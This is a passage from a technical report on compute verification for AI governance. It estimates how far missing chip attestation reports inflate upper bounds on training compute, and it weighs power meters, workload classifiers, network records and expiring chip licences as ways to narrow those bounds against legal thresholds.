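Let g be the share of chip-time that falls in gaps, and u the utilisation of the chips while they are working. If trusted counters cover the remaining chip-time, the verifier assumes peak throughput only during the gaps. The worst-case total, as a fraction of what the chips could have done at peak, is then (1 − g)u + g.

If the chips were idle during the gaps, they really performed (1 − g)u, and the overstatement ratio is:

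R = 1 + g / ((1 − g)u)

If they kept working at their usual pace, they performed u, and the ratio is:

R = 1 + g(1/u − 1)

At 40% utilisation, with 10% of chip-time in gaps, the bound is 1.28 times the true compute if the chips were idle during the gaps and 1.15 times if they kept working at the same rate. The ratio is higher for idle chips because the verifier counts the same amount of compute for the gaps in both cases, but idle chips did less work.

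| Share of chip-time in gaps | 40% utilisation, idle in gaps | 40% utilisation, working in gaps | 20% utilisation, idle in gaps | 20% utilisation, working in gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 2% | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 5% | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| 20% | 1.63 | 1.30 | 2.25 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 1.75 | 6.00 | 3.00 |

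Utilisation here is measured relative to the peak rate the verifier assumes for gaps. The 20% columns also apply to chips running at 40% of their 16-bit peak if the verifier has to assume an 8-bit peak twice as high. In the running example, where 5% of chip-time is missing and the chips are still working, the ratio is 1.08 at the 16-bit peak and 1.20 at the 8-bit peak.

For small gaps, each 1% of idle chip-time adds about 2.5% to the total at 40% utilisation. Higher utilisation reduces this effect. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55.2% utilisation on 12,288 GPUs. At that level, a 10% gap gives a ratio of 1.20 if the chips were idle or 1.08 if they were working.

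Measured effective training times give a rough idea of how large g could be. If the counters covered only productive training, and the chips did nothing during the remaining gap, the ratio at 40% utilisation would be 1.08 for ByteDance's 97% and 1.28 for a run at 90%. At 100,000 GPUs, it would be 1.63 with Meta's fault-tolerant method and 4.2 without it. These ratios are probably too high, since chips spend some of their unproductive time repeating lost work, which counts as operations performed. But they show why a record that works well on 10,000 chips might be almost useless on 100,000.

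### Where the excess would come from in Llama 3

Suppose a verifier had received every membership report from Llama 3's training but, without trusted counters, had to charge all the chip-hours at peak. Meta gives the run's compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. In the main 16,384-chip configuration, each chip averaged 400 trillion operations a second, or 41% of its 16-bit peak. Dividing one by the other gives 26.4 million chip-hours of productive work. (This is approximate, because the rate was 430 trillion on 8,192 chips and 380 trillion when training on very long texts.)

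If effective training time was 90%, the chips spent a combined total of about 29.3 million hours in the job. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the upper bound is 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, or 2.7 times the compute Meta reported. That bound is slightly over California's threshold of 10²⁶, although the run used only 38% of the threshold amount. At the 8-bit peak, the bound would be about 2.1 × 10²⁶.

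The table breaks down the excess at the 16-bit peak by cause. The last row is in addition to the 1.04 × 10²⁶ because it covers broken servers that were no longer in the job.

| Cause of the excess | Operations added |
| --- | --- |
| Chips running below peak during productive training | 5.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Time spent stopped, restarting or repeating lost work | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Broken servers away for three to five days each | 0.9–1.5 × 10²⁴ |

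More than four-fifths of the excess comes from ordinary utilisation, so collecting reports more reliably would hardly lower the bound. A trusted counter that kept running through restarts would remove the excess in the first row and nearly all of it in the second, leaving a ratio of 1.02 to 1.04.

The counter would read somewhat more than 3.8 × 10²⁵, because it would include work the chips repeated after crashes. On the B200 cluster, crashes destroyed 22.6 hours of progress out of 1,294 hours of training, or 1.7%. Recomputing activations would add less than usual, because Meta avoided it when training on sequences of 8,000 tokens.

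### Broken servers and idle spares

The repair times in the table are assumptions. In *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) simulated a cluster with Llama 3's failure rate, assuming that each hardware failure lasts three or five days and each software failure three hours. They suggest that the hardware repair times may be too short for replacing hardware in high demand.

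Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which is about six hardware failures a day. If each failure took a whole eight-chip server out of service, between 145 and 242 chips would be missing at any moment, or 0.9–1.5% of the 16,384 in the job. If only the faulty chip were removed, the share would be 0.1–0.2%. Cui and colleagues found that GPU servers on Delta, the University of Illinois system, were available 99.5% of the time, and the remaining 0.5% falls between these two estimates.

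The 10,000-chip run was 3% below the European threshold, so broken chips equivalent to only about 1.2% of its chip-time would push the ceiling over it. The calculations below apply Meta's two failure rates to that run. They assume that the counters on the working chips are trusted, that there is no evidence about the broken ones, and that a server is sent away after every failure.

| Failure rate | Length of each repair | Broken chips, as a share of the run's chip-time | Ceiling |
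| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSC-2's | 3 days | 0.7% | 9.87 × 10²⁴ |
| RSC-2's | 5 days | 1.2% | 9.99 × 10²⁴ |
| RSC-1's | 3 days | 2.0% | 1.02 × 10²⁵ |
| RSC-1's | 5 days | 3.3% | 1.05 × 10²⁵ |

The training is the same in all four rows, but the ceiling is below 10²⁵ on the more reliable cluster and above it on the other. The estimates are probably somewhat high, because some of Meta's failures involved file systems or network links, and not all of those would need a long repair. But when a run is this close to a limit, even short repairs can push the ceiling over it.

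Spare chips could add more to the bound than broken servers. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Alibaba holds 6% of its GPUs in reserve, that Google keeps standby groups of TPUs, and that ByteDance sizes its reserve to cover all but the worst 1% of its failure history. If six of every 100 chips are spares and the verifier has no evidence of what they are doing, counting them at peak adds 16% to a run at 40% utilisation. Llama 3 is a more extreme case, because Meta trained it inside a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs and at least a third of them were outside the job. If the verifier knew nothing about those chips, the ceiling of 1.04 × 10²⁶ would rise by half.

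A spare server also isn't necessarily idle. The B200 cluster had 63 servers, of which 60 trained the main model. When operators distrusted a server, they kept it out of the main job by giving it a small job of its own. One server spent 793 hours like this. A scheduler log showing that server outside the run would be accurate, but the verifier would be wrong to count its compute as zero. Three servers accounted for over half of all exclusions, so an inspector would know where to look first.

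Administrative mistakes can prolong a gap too. After one hardware replacement on that cluster, the repaired servers couldn't join because nobody had renewed the GPU licences, and automatic restarts kept failing for hours. Attestation certificates for replacement chips could easily cause a similar delay.

Newer machines link more chips together, so a single failure affects more of them. Arfeen and colleagues calculate that when a job divides each layer of its model among 64 linked chips, 0.1% of the chips being broken can make about 6% of the cluster unavailable. In their simulation, the cluster spent 81% of a 15-day period with more than 0.1% of its chips broken. The healthy chips in an affected group can still do other work, and Arfeen and colleagues propose lending them to lower-priority jobs. If the verifier had no counts for chips stranded this way, a 6% gap would give a ratio of 1.16.

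### When one failure voids the whole cluster's interval

So far, a failure has left a gap only on the chips that stopped reporting. A simpler scheme might check the whole cluster at once and accept the result only if every chip responds. After a single failure, the verifier would then have to treat the whole cluster's time since the last successful check as a gap.

If failures are independent and arrive at a steady average rate, the share of intervals that contain at least one is:

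V = 1 − e^(−T/M)

Here T is the length of the interval and M is the average time between failures. The ratios in brackets assume that the chips ran at 40% utilisation throughout the voided intervals and that the verifier counted them at the 16-bit peak.

| Job | One-hour intervals voided | Ten-minute intervals voided | One-minute intervals voided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 504 B200s, a stop every 56 hours | 1.8% (1.03) | 0.3% (1.00) | 0.03% (1.00) |
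| Llama 3, a stop every 3.1 hours | 28% (1.41) | 5% (1.08) | 0.5% (1.01) |
| 131,072 GPUs, a projected stop every 14 minutes | 99% (2.48) | 52% (1.77) | 7% (1.10) |

With hourly checks on the largest job, the scheme would hardly improve on the ratio of 2.5 that results from having no counters. Keeping a separate record for each chip avoids this. If each of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions voided an hour for only one eight-chip server, the gaps would total 3,352 chip-hours out of 21.2 million, or 0.016%.

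Shorter reporting intervals are very useful if one failure voids everything, but make little difference if records are separate. A crash happens on average halfway through an interval, so hourly reporting leaves about 30 minutes unreported before it, while the repair afterwards may take days. A verifier with separate records would therefore gain much more from sealing broken servers promptly than from switching to reports every minute. More frequent reports would add little data, though, since 100,000 reports of 200 bytes each total 20 MB.

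When a job is made of replicas, an intermediate rule can void only the replica that a failure hits. According to Arfeen and colleagues, a replica typically has 128 to 2,000 GPUs. At RSC-1's failure rate, a 100,000-GPU job would have about 3.4 failures an hour. If each voided an hour for 2,000 chips, at most 6.8% of chip-time would be missing. The same failures would void 97% of hourly intervals under a whole-cluster rule, but only 0.03% of chip-time if each voided only one server's hour.

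The operator's restart procedure can also turn one failure into a gap on every chip. Lao and colleagues report that restarts of an 8,192-GPU job at a large cloud provider took 6.47 minutes on average. Stopping the job and finding replacement servers took about two minutes, and loading the checkpoint, reconnecting the chips and warming up the software took the rest. Healthy chips don't have to lose their counts during any of these steps. But suppose the operator power-cycled every chip at each of Llama 3's 466 interruptions, resetting the counters, and the new counts started only when training resumed.

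| Reporting interval | Share of chip-time in gaps | Overstatement ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hour | 22% | 1.38 |
| Ten minutes | 7% | 1.15 |
| One minute | 4% | 1.11 |

These figures assume that Llama 3's restarts also took 6.47 minutes and that the chips were idle during them. Restarts alone would then take up about 4% of the time, so even continuous reporting wouldn't bring the ratio down to 1. If counters kept running on the healthy chips, almost all of this excess would disappear.

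Under the causal log, power-cycling lowers the total instead, so a verifier using both methods would need counters that survive a restart and a separate record of when each new session began.

Longer stoppages would make the bound overstate compute by more. On the B200 cluster, the median time between one training session and the next was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when people did. One manual recovery took 53 hours. The main job still occupied the cluster 96.6% of the time, so if every stoppage left a gap in the attestations from all the chips, the ratio would be about 1.09.

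### Reports that get lost

These reliability studies count failures and interruptions. They don't measure how often a working chip's attestation report would fail to arrive, so the loss rates below are assumptions that cover a wide range. The independence of each loss is also an assumption.

| Chance of losing any one report | Chip-time in gaps, with separate records | Intervals voided by a whole-cluster rule, 10,000 chips | Intervals voided by a whole-cluster rule, 100,000 chips |
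| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1% | 10% |

With 100,000 chips and a loss rate of 1 in 100,000, all the reports arrive in only 37% of intervals. To keep voided intervals below 1%, the network could lose no more than about one report in ten million. With separate records, the ratio for chips that kept working would be only 1.02 even if 1% of reports went missing.

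A cumulative counter helps with this kind of loss, because the next report to arrive also covers the period of any missing reports, unless the chip has reset in between. Reporting more often doesn't help, because every round has the same chance of being incomplete.

When a chip fails, the operator's monitoring may not show exactly when. Monitoring on the B200 cluster recorded about 750 metrics every 30 seconds, but error codes immediately identified both the server and the time in only 10 of 21 server failures. Four of the others were slowdowns, and four had no known cause. Kokolis and colleagues found many hardware failures that they couldn't attribute, including some in which the server had stopped responding to its health checks. A verifier trying to shorten gaps by matching them to error logs would often find no matching entry.

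### Outages that hit many chips at once

Real failures are not independent. On Delta, roughly 15% of errors on the links between GPUs affected at least two GPUs, and 35 errors affected all eight GPUs in a server. One failing job can also displace many others. On Meta's research clusters, a 1,024-GPU job failed and restarted 35 times, and its restarts displaced lower-priority jobs 548 times, affecting more than 7,000 GPUs. Each displacement would change the membership record, even though most of those GPUs were not faulty.

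For a given average failure rate, a whole-cluster rule wastes less when failures occur close together. Ten failures spread over a day could void ten intervals, but ten in the same hour void only one. If each of 100,000 chips independently loses one report in 100,000, 63% of intervals are incomplete. If the same loss rate comes entirely from outages in the verifier's collection system, each of which loses a whole round of reports, only one interval in 100,000 is incomplete. A verifier therefore can't use the average loss rate alone to predict how many intervals it will lose.

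With separate records, clustering doesn't change the average amount of chip-time in gaps, but it makes the amount in any one run much harder to predict. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, none of them caused by GPU errors. At that rate, a 90-day run would have a 57% chance of at least one. A verifier who estimated gaps from GPU failure rates would leave these outages out.

Suppose one such outage reset every counter in the 10,000-chip example, and the verifier had no evidence about the chips for the following 24 hours. Counting that day at the 16-bit peak rate would add 2.7 × 10²³ operations, about nine-tenths of the margin between the run and the European threshold. Any other cluster-wide gap of more than about two and a half hours would then push the bound above the threshold.

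## Narrowing the bound with other evidence

In the 10,000-chip example, one day without evidence added 2.7 × 10²³ operations to the ceiling, because the verifier had to assume that every chip ran at peak. If other evidence sets a limit below peak that the operator could not have exceeded, the verifier can use that limit instead, and the total is still a ceiling. Evidence that only shows what the chips probably did improves the best estimate but can't lower the ceiling.

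### Power

A verifier can put its own meter on a chip's power supply, and the meter keeps working when the chip stops reporting. Every operation uses some energy, so the reading limits how much the chip could have computed. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how tight that limit is. Their measure, β, is the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the reading, as a share of the chip's peak computation in the number format of its declared work. β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format.

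The energy a chip uses over some period has three parts:

E = r × C + q × X + E₀

C is the number of declared operations and X the number of hidden ones. The average energy per operation is r for declared work and q for hidden work. E₀ is the overhead, the energy the chip uses even when it isn't computing. The meter measures only the total energy, E. The operator controls the number format, the values being multiplied, the chip's voltage and where the data sits in memory, all of which affect the energy per operation.

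The verifier can raise an alarm only if E is higher than honest work could explain, so it has to allow for declared work at its most expensive and overhead at its highest. A cheater can run the declared work cheaply, keep the overhead low and spend the difference on hidden operations. This gives the energy budget:

X ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × C + ΔE₀] / q_min

Here r_max and r_min are the most and least energy a declared operation can use, ΔE₀ is the range of possible energy overhead, and q_min is the least energy a hidden operation can use. The hidden work must also fit into the capacity the declared work leaves free, which is (1 − h) × γ, as in the worst-case calculation. β is the smaller of these two limits.

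Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on an A100. A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the values being multiplied. To estimate the energy used by hidden work, they measured how fast energy use rose as they added more of it to a fixed ten-second period. An 8-bit operation used at least 0.51 picojoules. The overhead ranged from 59.8 to 101 watts across several idle states, after they allowed 5% for meter error.

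As declared utilisation rises, the energy limit loosens, because more declared work can mask more hidden work, while the capacity limit tightens. The two limits meet at 42% utilisation, where β peaks at 1.16, so the running example's 40% is close to the worst case. At 40%, capacity alone would allow hidden 8-bit work equal to 1.2 times the chip's 16-bit peak, and the meter lowers that only to 1.11 times.

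Because this bound may overstate what an operator could hide, Kimpson and colleagues also built cheating schedules that used no more energy than the meter test allowed. The best schedule hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity at 21.6% utilisation, where the formula gives a bound of 0.72. An operator could therefore hide compute from the meter, though exactly how much is uncertain.

β falls if the verifier knows more, or assumes more, about what happened. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

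| Added condition | Worst-case β | Is it still a ceiling? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The verifier has confirmed the declared work and its format | 1.16 | Yes, if the measured energy costs hold |
| The verifier observes clock speed and data location, and measures the energy cost by re-running the declared work | 0.34 | Only if its own chips' energy cost is within 0.05 picojoules of the operator's |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two transformer blocks that the researchers measured | 0.071 | No, because the operator might find cheaper useful work |
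| The chip was busy throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 | No, for the same reason |

The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, because a chip can use less energy per operation at a lower speed and voltage. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing clock speed is deployable yet. Without such a method, re-running the declared work leaves β at about 1.

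The third row makes the largest further reduction, but it assumes that the operator was doing useful computation. The 8-bit operations that used the least energy in the experiments multiplied zeros, which is useless. When the researchers ran a layer from a trained language model on real text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much. They don't claim that all useful computation uses this much energy, so a bound based on this figure is conditional on the operator's computation using at least that much per operation.

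Even the tightest conditions wouldn't establish that the run in the running example stayed below the European threshold. At 40% utilisation they give a β of 0.048, which over 90 days on 10,000 chips comes to 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the run's margin below the threshold.

### Power readings from idle chips

A meter is much more useful for a broken chip or a spare, which has no declared work to provide cover. Kimpson and colleagues don't calculate this case, but it follows from their formula. With declared utilisation at zero, only the 41.2-watt uncertainty in overhead remains:

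β(0) = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 0.26

An A100 could therefore perform at most 81 trillion hidden operations a second while drawing no more power than an idle chip might. This is 26% of its 16-bit peak, or 13% of its 8-bit peak. Subtracting 59.8 watts, the lowest overhead, from any other power reading and dividing the result by 0.51 picojoules gives the limit for that reading.

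| Metered power | Most operations per second | Share of the 16-bit peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 W | 20 trillion | 6% |
| 101 W | 81 trillion | 26% |
| 150 W | 177 trillion | 57% |
| 219 W | 312 trillion | 100% |
| 378 W or more | 624 trillion (the 8-bit peak) | 200% |

In the earlier calculation for the 10,000-chip run, broken servers with RSC-1's failure rate and five-day repairs raised the ceiling to 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations. If meters showed that the chips in those servers drew no more than 101 watts throughout, the ceiling would be 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold. Metering would lower the ceiling little or not at all for a busy chip that failed to report, because its power draw would be consistent with a high rate of computation.

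These limits are provisional. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't control the chip's clock, so they didn't measure how much less energy operations use at lower voltage. They estimate that voltage could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. If hidden operations used less energy by that full factor, the idle figure would rise from 0.26 to 0.39. They also read energy from a sensor on the chip. An external meter would include losses in power conversion and cooling, which would widen the range of possible overhead.

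Each meter also has to cover a single chip, or at most a small group. For 10,000 idle A100s behind one meter, the uncertainty in overhead adds up to 412 kilowatts, enough to run about 1,300 of them at full 8-bit speed while the others sit idle. Kimpson and colleagues leave the bound for a whole facility as an open question.

### Estimating the number of operations

An estimator predicts how much computation a chip probably did, rather than how much it could have done with the energy it used. A 2026 experiment tested this on two linked V100s, which are older NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, using 88 small language-model training workloads. In each of 200 random splits, the estimator learned from two-thirds of the workloads and predicted the number of operations in the rest.

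The most accurate version, a small neural network, had a median error of 10.4%. A simpler formula that used only power had a median error of 12.9%, and adding memory activity and traffic between the two chips raised the error to 15.1%. This is encouraging for a verifier who has only a power meter, though the experiment took its power readings from the GPUs' own sensors.

Adversarial workloads raised the median error to about 25%. In the worst case, the estimate was 41% below the number of operations the chips had performed. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on ordinary workloads but the most vulnerable to adversarial ones.

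A median error can't serve as a ceiling because half of the tested workloads had larger errors. Even when the mean error is low, some workloads can have large errors, and an operator who wanted to cheat would look for those workloads. In an earlier version of the experiment, on a small single-board computer, the mean error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the random splits at least one of the seven test workloads was off by more than 10%.

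The verifier could add a margin based on the worst result. An estimate that is 41% too low has to be multiplied by 1.69, so 9.7 × 10²⁴ would become 1.6 × 10²⁵. But the margin would cover only the attacks in the experiment, and the same person designed both the estimator and the attacks. A larger cluster wouldn't solve the problem either, because most chips in a training run do similar work and their errors would probably be in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

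The estimator also predicts required operations rather than executed ones, so if the chips recomputed activations, even a perfect prediction would be too low to serve as an upper bound.

### Recognising the kind of work

Other systems try to identify the kind of work a chip is doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU. Rahman and Tajdari also tested it on 20 families of disguised training, each time leaving the tested family out of the classifier's examples. Detection fell below 90% for five of the families, and accuracy on the hardest workloads ranged from 43% to 87%.

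This method needs hardware that prevents the operator from switching off or forging the readings, but an external probe does not. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200, a newer NVIDIA GPU, and recorded five seconds at a time. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. They also disguised training in four ways and tested a classifier on each disguise after it had been shown only the other three. It detected at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises and 48–88% for the fourth, depending on the model. An extra rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

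*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach on the same type of GPU. Its monitor learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

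The approach depends on the reference recordings of declared work. If the operator ran training while the verifier was making the recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. If a recording left out a type of declared work, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, so the verifier would at least know something was wrong.

A gap that a classifier labels "not training" still can't count as zero compute. The classifier might be wrong, and a disguise that works on one chip would probably work on a thousand. The label may also be correct without settling whether the compute counts legally. Generating synthetic data, for example, is inference, but it counts under the European rules. None of these classifiers counts operations, so they can't measure how much computation a chip did in either case.

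Kimpson's monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A verifier could investigate only signals that persist for longer, but would then be more likely to miss short episodes of hidden work.

Classifiers could still support a claim that a chip was idle. The probes in these experiments measure only variations in current, not steady current, so they complement an ordinary power meter. If the meter read low and the probe picked up the usual pattern of an idle chip, the best estimate for the gap would be close to zero, but the ceiling would still have to use the limit from the meter.

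### Re-running a sample of the work

When a chip's own reports are missing, the operator might still have records of what the chip was doing. As in compute accounting, the verifier can test these records by re-running some of the work. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system for rival governments. Devices on the network cables hash the traffic to and from groups of servers and send the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the traffic itself. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into an isolated facility that repeats the computation.

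Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure:

- If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright.
- If the repeated computation gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the work, or there may have been a technical fault.
- If the two sides' own computers disagree about the result, the facility releases no result, and the disagreement needs investigating.

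Random sampling gives a statistical limit on false records. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, k checks will find at least one false record with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here p is the share of records that are false. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If 3% are false, roughly the margin in the running example, about 106 checks would give the same chance. Each record would have to cover the same amount of chip-time, or the verifier would have to check records that cover more chip-time more often. Otherwise the operator could hide most of its extra work behind a few records that each cover a lot of chip-time.

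Sampling tests only the work that the operator declared. If re-running confirms that an A100 spent a gap doing 16-bit work at 40% utilisation, the chip still had the spare capacity calculated earlier, 1.2 times its 16-bit peak. Compared with assuming the chip ran at its 8-bit peak for the whole gap, this evidence lowers the compute counted for the gap by 40% if the confirmed work belonged to another job, or by 20% if it belonged to the run and must also be counted.

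Combining methods helps more. If the verifier also had a power meter and could observe the chip's clock and the location of its data, the formula from Kimpson and colleagues would put the hidden capacity at about 0.3 instead of 1.2. This again assumes that energy measurements on the verifier's chips match the operator's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation.

### Limits on links between groups of chips

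If a group of chips can't send results to the run, the verifier can leave that group's attestation gaps out of the run's total. At the 50,000-chip site described earlier, isolating the run's chips from the others would safely cut the excess from 6.6% to 1.5%.

Complete isolation is rarely practical, so the verifier might instead limit how much data can pass between groups. Scher and Thiergart consider enforcing such limits with external networking equipment. Chips that train one model together must exchange a lot of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are small. But the difference shrinks when thousands of chips serve customers, as the earlier estimate of 40 GB a second for a 100,000-GPU cluster suggests.

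A full set of 16-bit gradients for a model with 405 billion parameters is about 810 GB. The table shows how often groups could exchange a full, uncompressed set over links of different speeds.

| Limit on the link | Time to send 810 GB | Exchanges in 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 GB a second | 20 seconds | 384,000 |
| 1 GB a second | 13.5 minutes | 9,600 |
| 1 MB a second | 9.4 days | 10 |

A limit high enough for ordinary customer traffic might therefore also allow joint training. At 1 MB a second, groups could exchange full gradients only about ten times in 90 days. Training one large model that way would be hard, though compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often would help the operator. The verifier would need evidence of the minimum communication that useful training requires, and that minimum could fall as methods improve.

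Text takes much less space than gradients. At roughly four bytes a token, a link limited to 1 MB a second could carry 1.9 trillion tokens in 90 days, so one group could generate a very large synthetic dataset for another. If the rule counts the compute used to generate that data, the verifier could leave the first group's attestation gaps out of the bound only if it also knew what had crossed the link.

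### Records of network traffic

The recording device proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* could provide this knowledge if it covered every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Besides hashing the traffic, it would rewrite unused packet fields and change packet timing, because an operator could hide information in either. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as a small engineering team for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

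These records would make it harder to take the results of hidden computation out of the data centre, though they wouldn't stop the computation itself. If every outgoing message had a confirmed explanation, chips elsewhere couldn't have received unexplained data from that data centre, and the verifier could leave its attestation gaps out of the bound for a run at another site. If the verifier checked only a sample of the messages, this conclusion would be statistical. It would also depend on physical monitoring of the site, since someone could carry out a disk or add a cable.

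In the main proposal, the device doesn't record traffic inside the data centre, so it can't help with gaps on chips that share an internal network with the run. Cankaya would place recording devices closer to the servers, with each monitored group of chips behind its own boundary. The verifier could then separate the run from other jobs and spare chips in the same building. But the links used for training within a group carry much more data than those at its boundary, which makes them harder and more expensive to record. All 10,000 chips in the running example would need these internal links, so boundary records wouldn't help with gaps among them.

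It is also unclear whether an operator could explain all of its outgoing traffic, because engineers' remote sessions, file transfers and other customers' data all use the same cables. Cankaya leaves open how feasible it would be to derive all outgoing data from the inputs. Any unexplained traffic would need its own limit, for the same reason as the slow link above.

### Licences that run out

A licence restricts in advance what a chip can do during a silence, whereas the methods so far only bound afterwards what it could have done. Petrie and Aarne suggest modifying the firmware of existing chips so that the chips need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep working. Renewal could depend on evidence that the chip's recent work followed the rules.

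The simplest licence would last for a fixed time. If each licence lasted a day and a chip stopped reporting for good, the verifier would add at most one day of peak use to the bound. A chip that stopped reporting on day 30 of the 90-day run would add 24 hours at peak instead of 1,440. Nobody would need to prove what happened to the chip afterwards, provided it couldn't run without a licence.

A licence could also run out after a fixed number of operations. The charge for a gap would then be:

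the smaller of (peak rate × length of the gap) and (operations left on the licence)

Suppose each licence covers one day's normal work for an A100 at 40% utilisation, which is 1.08 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip running at peak would use this up in 9.6 hours. The missing chip could then add at most 1/150 of the operations it would perform in 1,440 hours at peak.

Even without power meters, the same approach would help with the broken servers that raised the ceiling to 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations. The table assumes that every broken chip had a full licence left when it stopped reporting.

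| Licence | Ceiling if gaps use the 16-bit peak | Ceiling if gaps use the 8-bit peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 1.13 × 10²⁵ |
| One day | 9.86 × 10²⁴ | 1.002 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.08 × 10¹⁹ operations | 9.77 × 10²⁴ | 9.77 × 10²⁴ |

The operation limit gives the same ceiling for both formats, because a faster chip uses up its licence sooner. However, it needs a trustworthy count of operations, which current chips don't provide. A time limit would be nearly as effective here and needs only a trustworthy clock.

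A renewed licence of either kind should replace the previous one, not add to it. Otherwise an operator could collect a month's worth of licences before taking a chip out of contact. Short licences reduce the compute that must be counted for each gap, but they make an honest operator's training easier to interrupt. If a job needs all 10,000 chips at once, one late renewal could stop it. Chips could renew early to leave a safety margin, as long as no chip held more than the limit used in the calculation.

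Licences also need stronger protection than ordinary reports. A later inspection might expose a false report, but a chip that doesn't enforce its licence can keep computing until then. Petrie and Aarne say that guarantees about future use need an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if someone tampers with it. They warn that attackers with physical access can sometimes bypass the check that stops chips from loading unauthorised firmware. Licensing would probably also require the chip manufacturer's help, since firmware updates need its signature.

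### What each source can do for a gap

| Evidence | Main assumptions | Readiness | Effect on a gap | Ceiling or estimate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power meter on an idle chip | The verifier controls the meter, and the measured energy costs hold | Laboratory measurements on A100s | Lowers the charge to 26% of the 16-bit peak or less | Ceiling, if the energy costs hold |
| Power meter on a busy chip | As above, and the verifier has confirmed the declared work | Laboratory measurements on A100s | Removes little of the spare capacity | Ceiling, but the tightest versions depend on what the hidden work was |
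| Operation estimator | The work resembles the workloads used for calibration | Tested on two V100s | Suggests how much the chip did | Estimate |
| Workload classifier | Genuine readings and, for some methods, clean reference recordings | Tested on individual GPUs and servers with up to eight | Suggests whether the chip was training, serving a model or idle | Estimate |
| Re-running sampled work | The operator kept complete records that it can't change | System design | Confirms declared work but leaves spare capacity | Statistical limit on false records |
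| Limits on links | No other connection exists, and the limit is too low for useful exchange | The safe limit is unknown | Removes gaps on chips outside the run's group | Ceiling for jointly trained work, but not for synthetic data |
| Network records | Devices cover every cable, and the operator can explain what leaves | Design for a demonstration device | Removes gaps on chips whose results never reached the run | Ceiling with complete checks, statistical with samples |
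| Time-limited licence | A trustworthy clock, and a chip that can't run without a licence | Proposed firmware change | Caps the charge at peak rate for the time left | Ceiling |
| Operation-limited licence | As above, plus a trustworthy count | Needs counters that current chips lack | Caps the charge at the operations left | Ceiling |

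## Reaching a verdict when reports are missing

Once the verifier has used whatever other evidence it can get, it has an upper and a lower bound on the run's compute. Comparing these with a legal threshold gives one of three verdicts:

- The run was below the threshold if the upper bound is below it.
- The run was above the threshold if the lower bound reaches it.
- In every other case, the verdict is undetermined.

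The table applies this rule to the 10,000-chip run and three variations on it, using the 16-bit peak for gaps.

| Case | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict at 10²⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days, 5% of chip-time missing | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Undetermined |
| 90 days, 2% missing | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.996 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| 105 days, 5% missing | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | 1.22 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| 90 days, no trusted counters | 0 | 2.43 × 10²⁵ | Undetermined |

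The bounds in the first case don't make the middle of the range any likelier than the ends, so the midpoint, 9.8 × 10²⁴, can't settle the case even though it is under the threshold. An operator who deliberately used the gaps would be near the top of the range.

### What should follow an undetermined verdict

The verifier can start by telling the operator how much evidence would be enough. In the first case, the upper bound has to fall by 4.3 × 10²³ operations, so the operator has to prove that its chips were idle for about 385,000 of the 1.08 million missing chip-hours. If the evidence instead shows that the chips were working on the run at their usual 40% utilization, it has to cover about 641,000 chip-hours.

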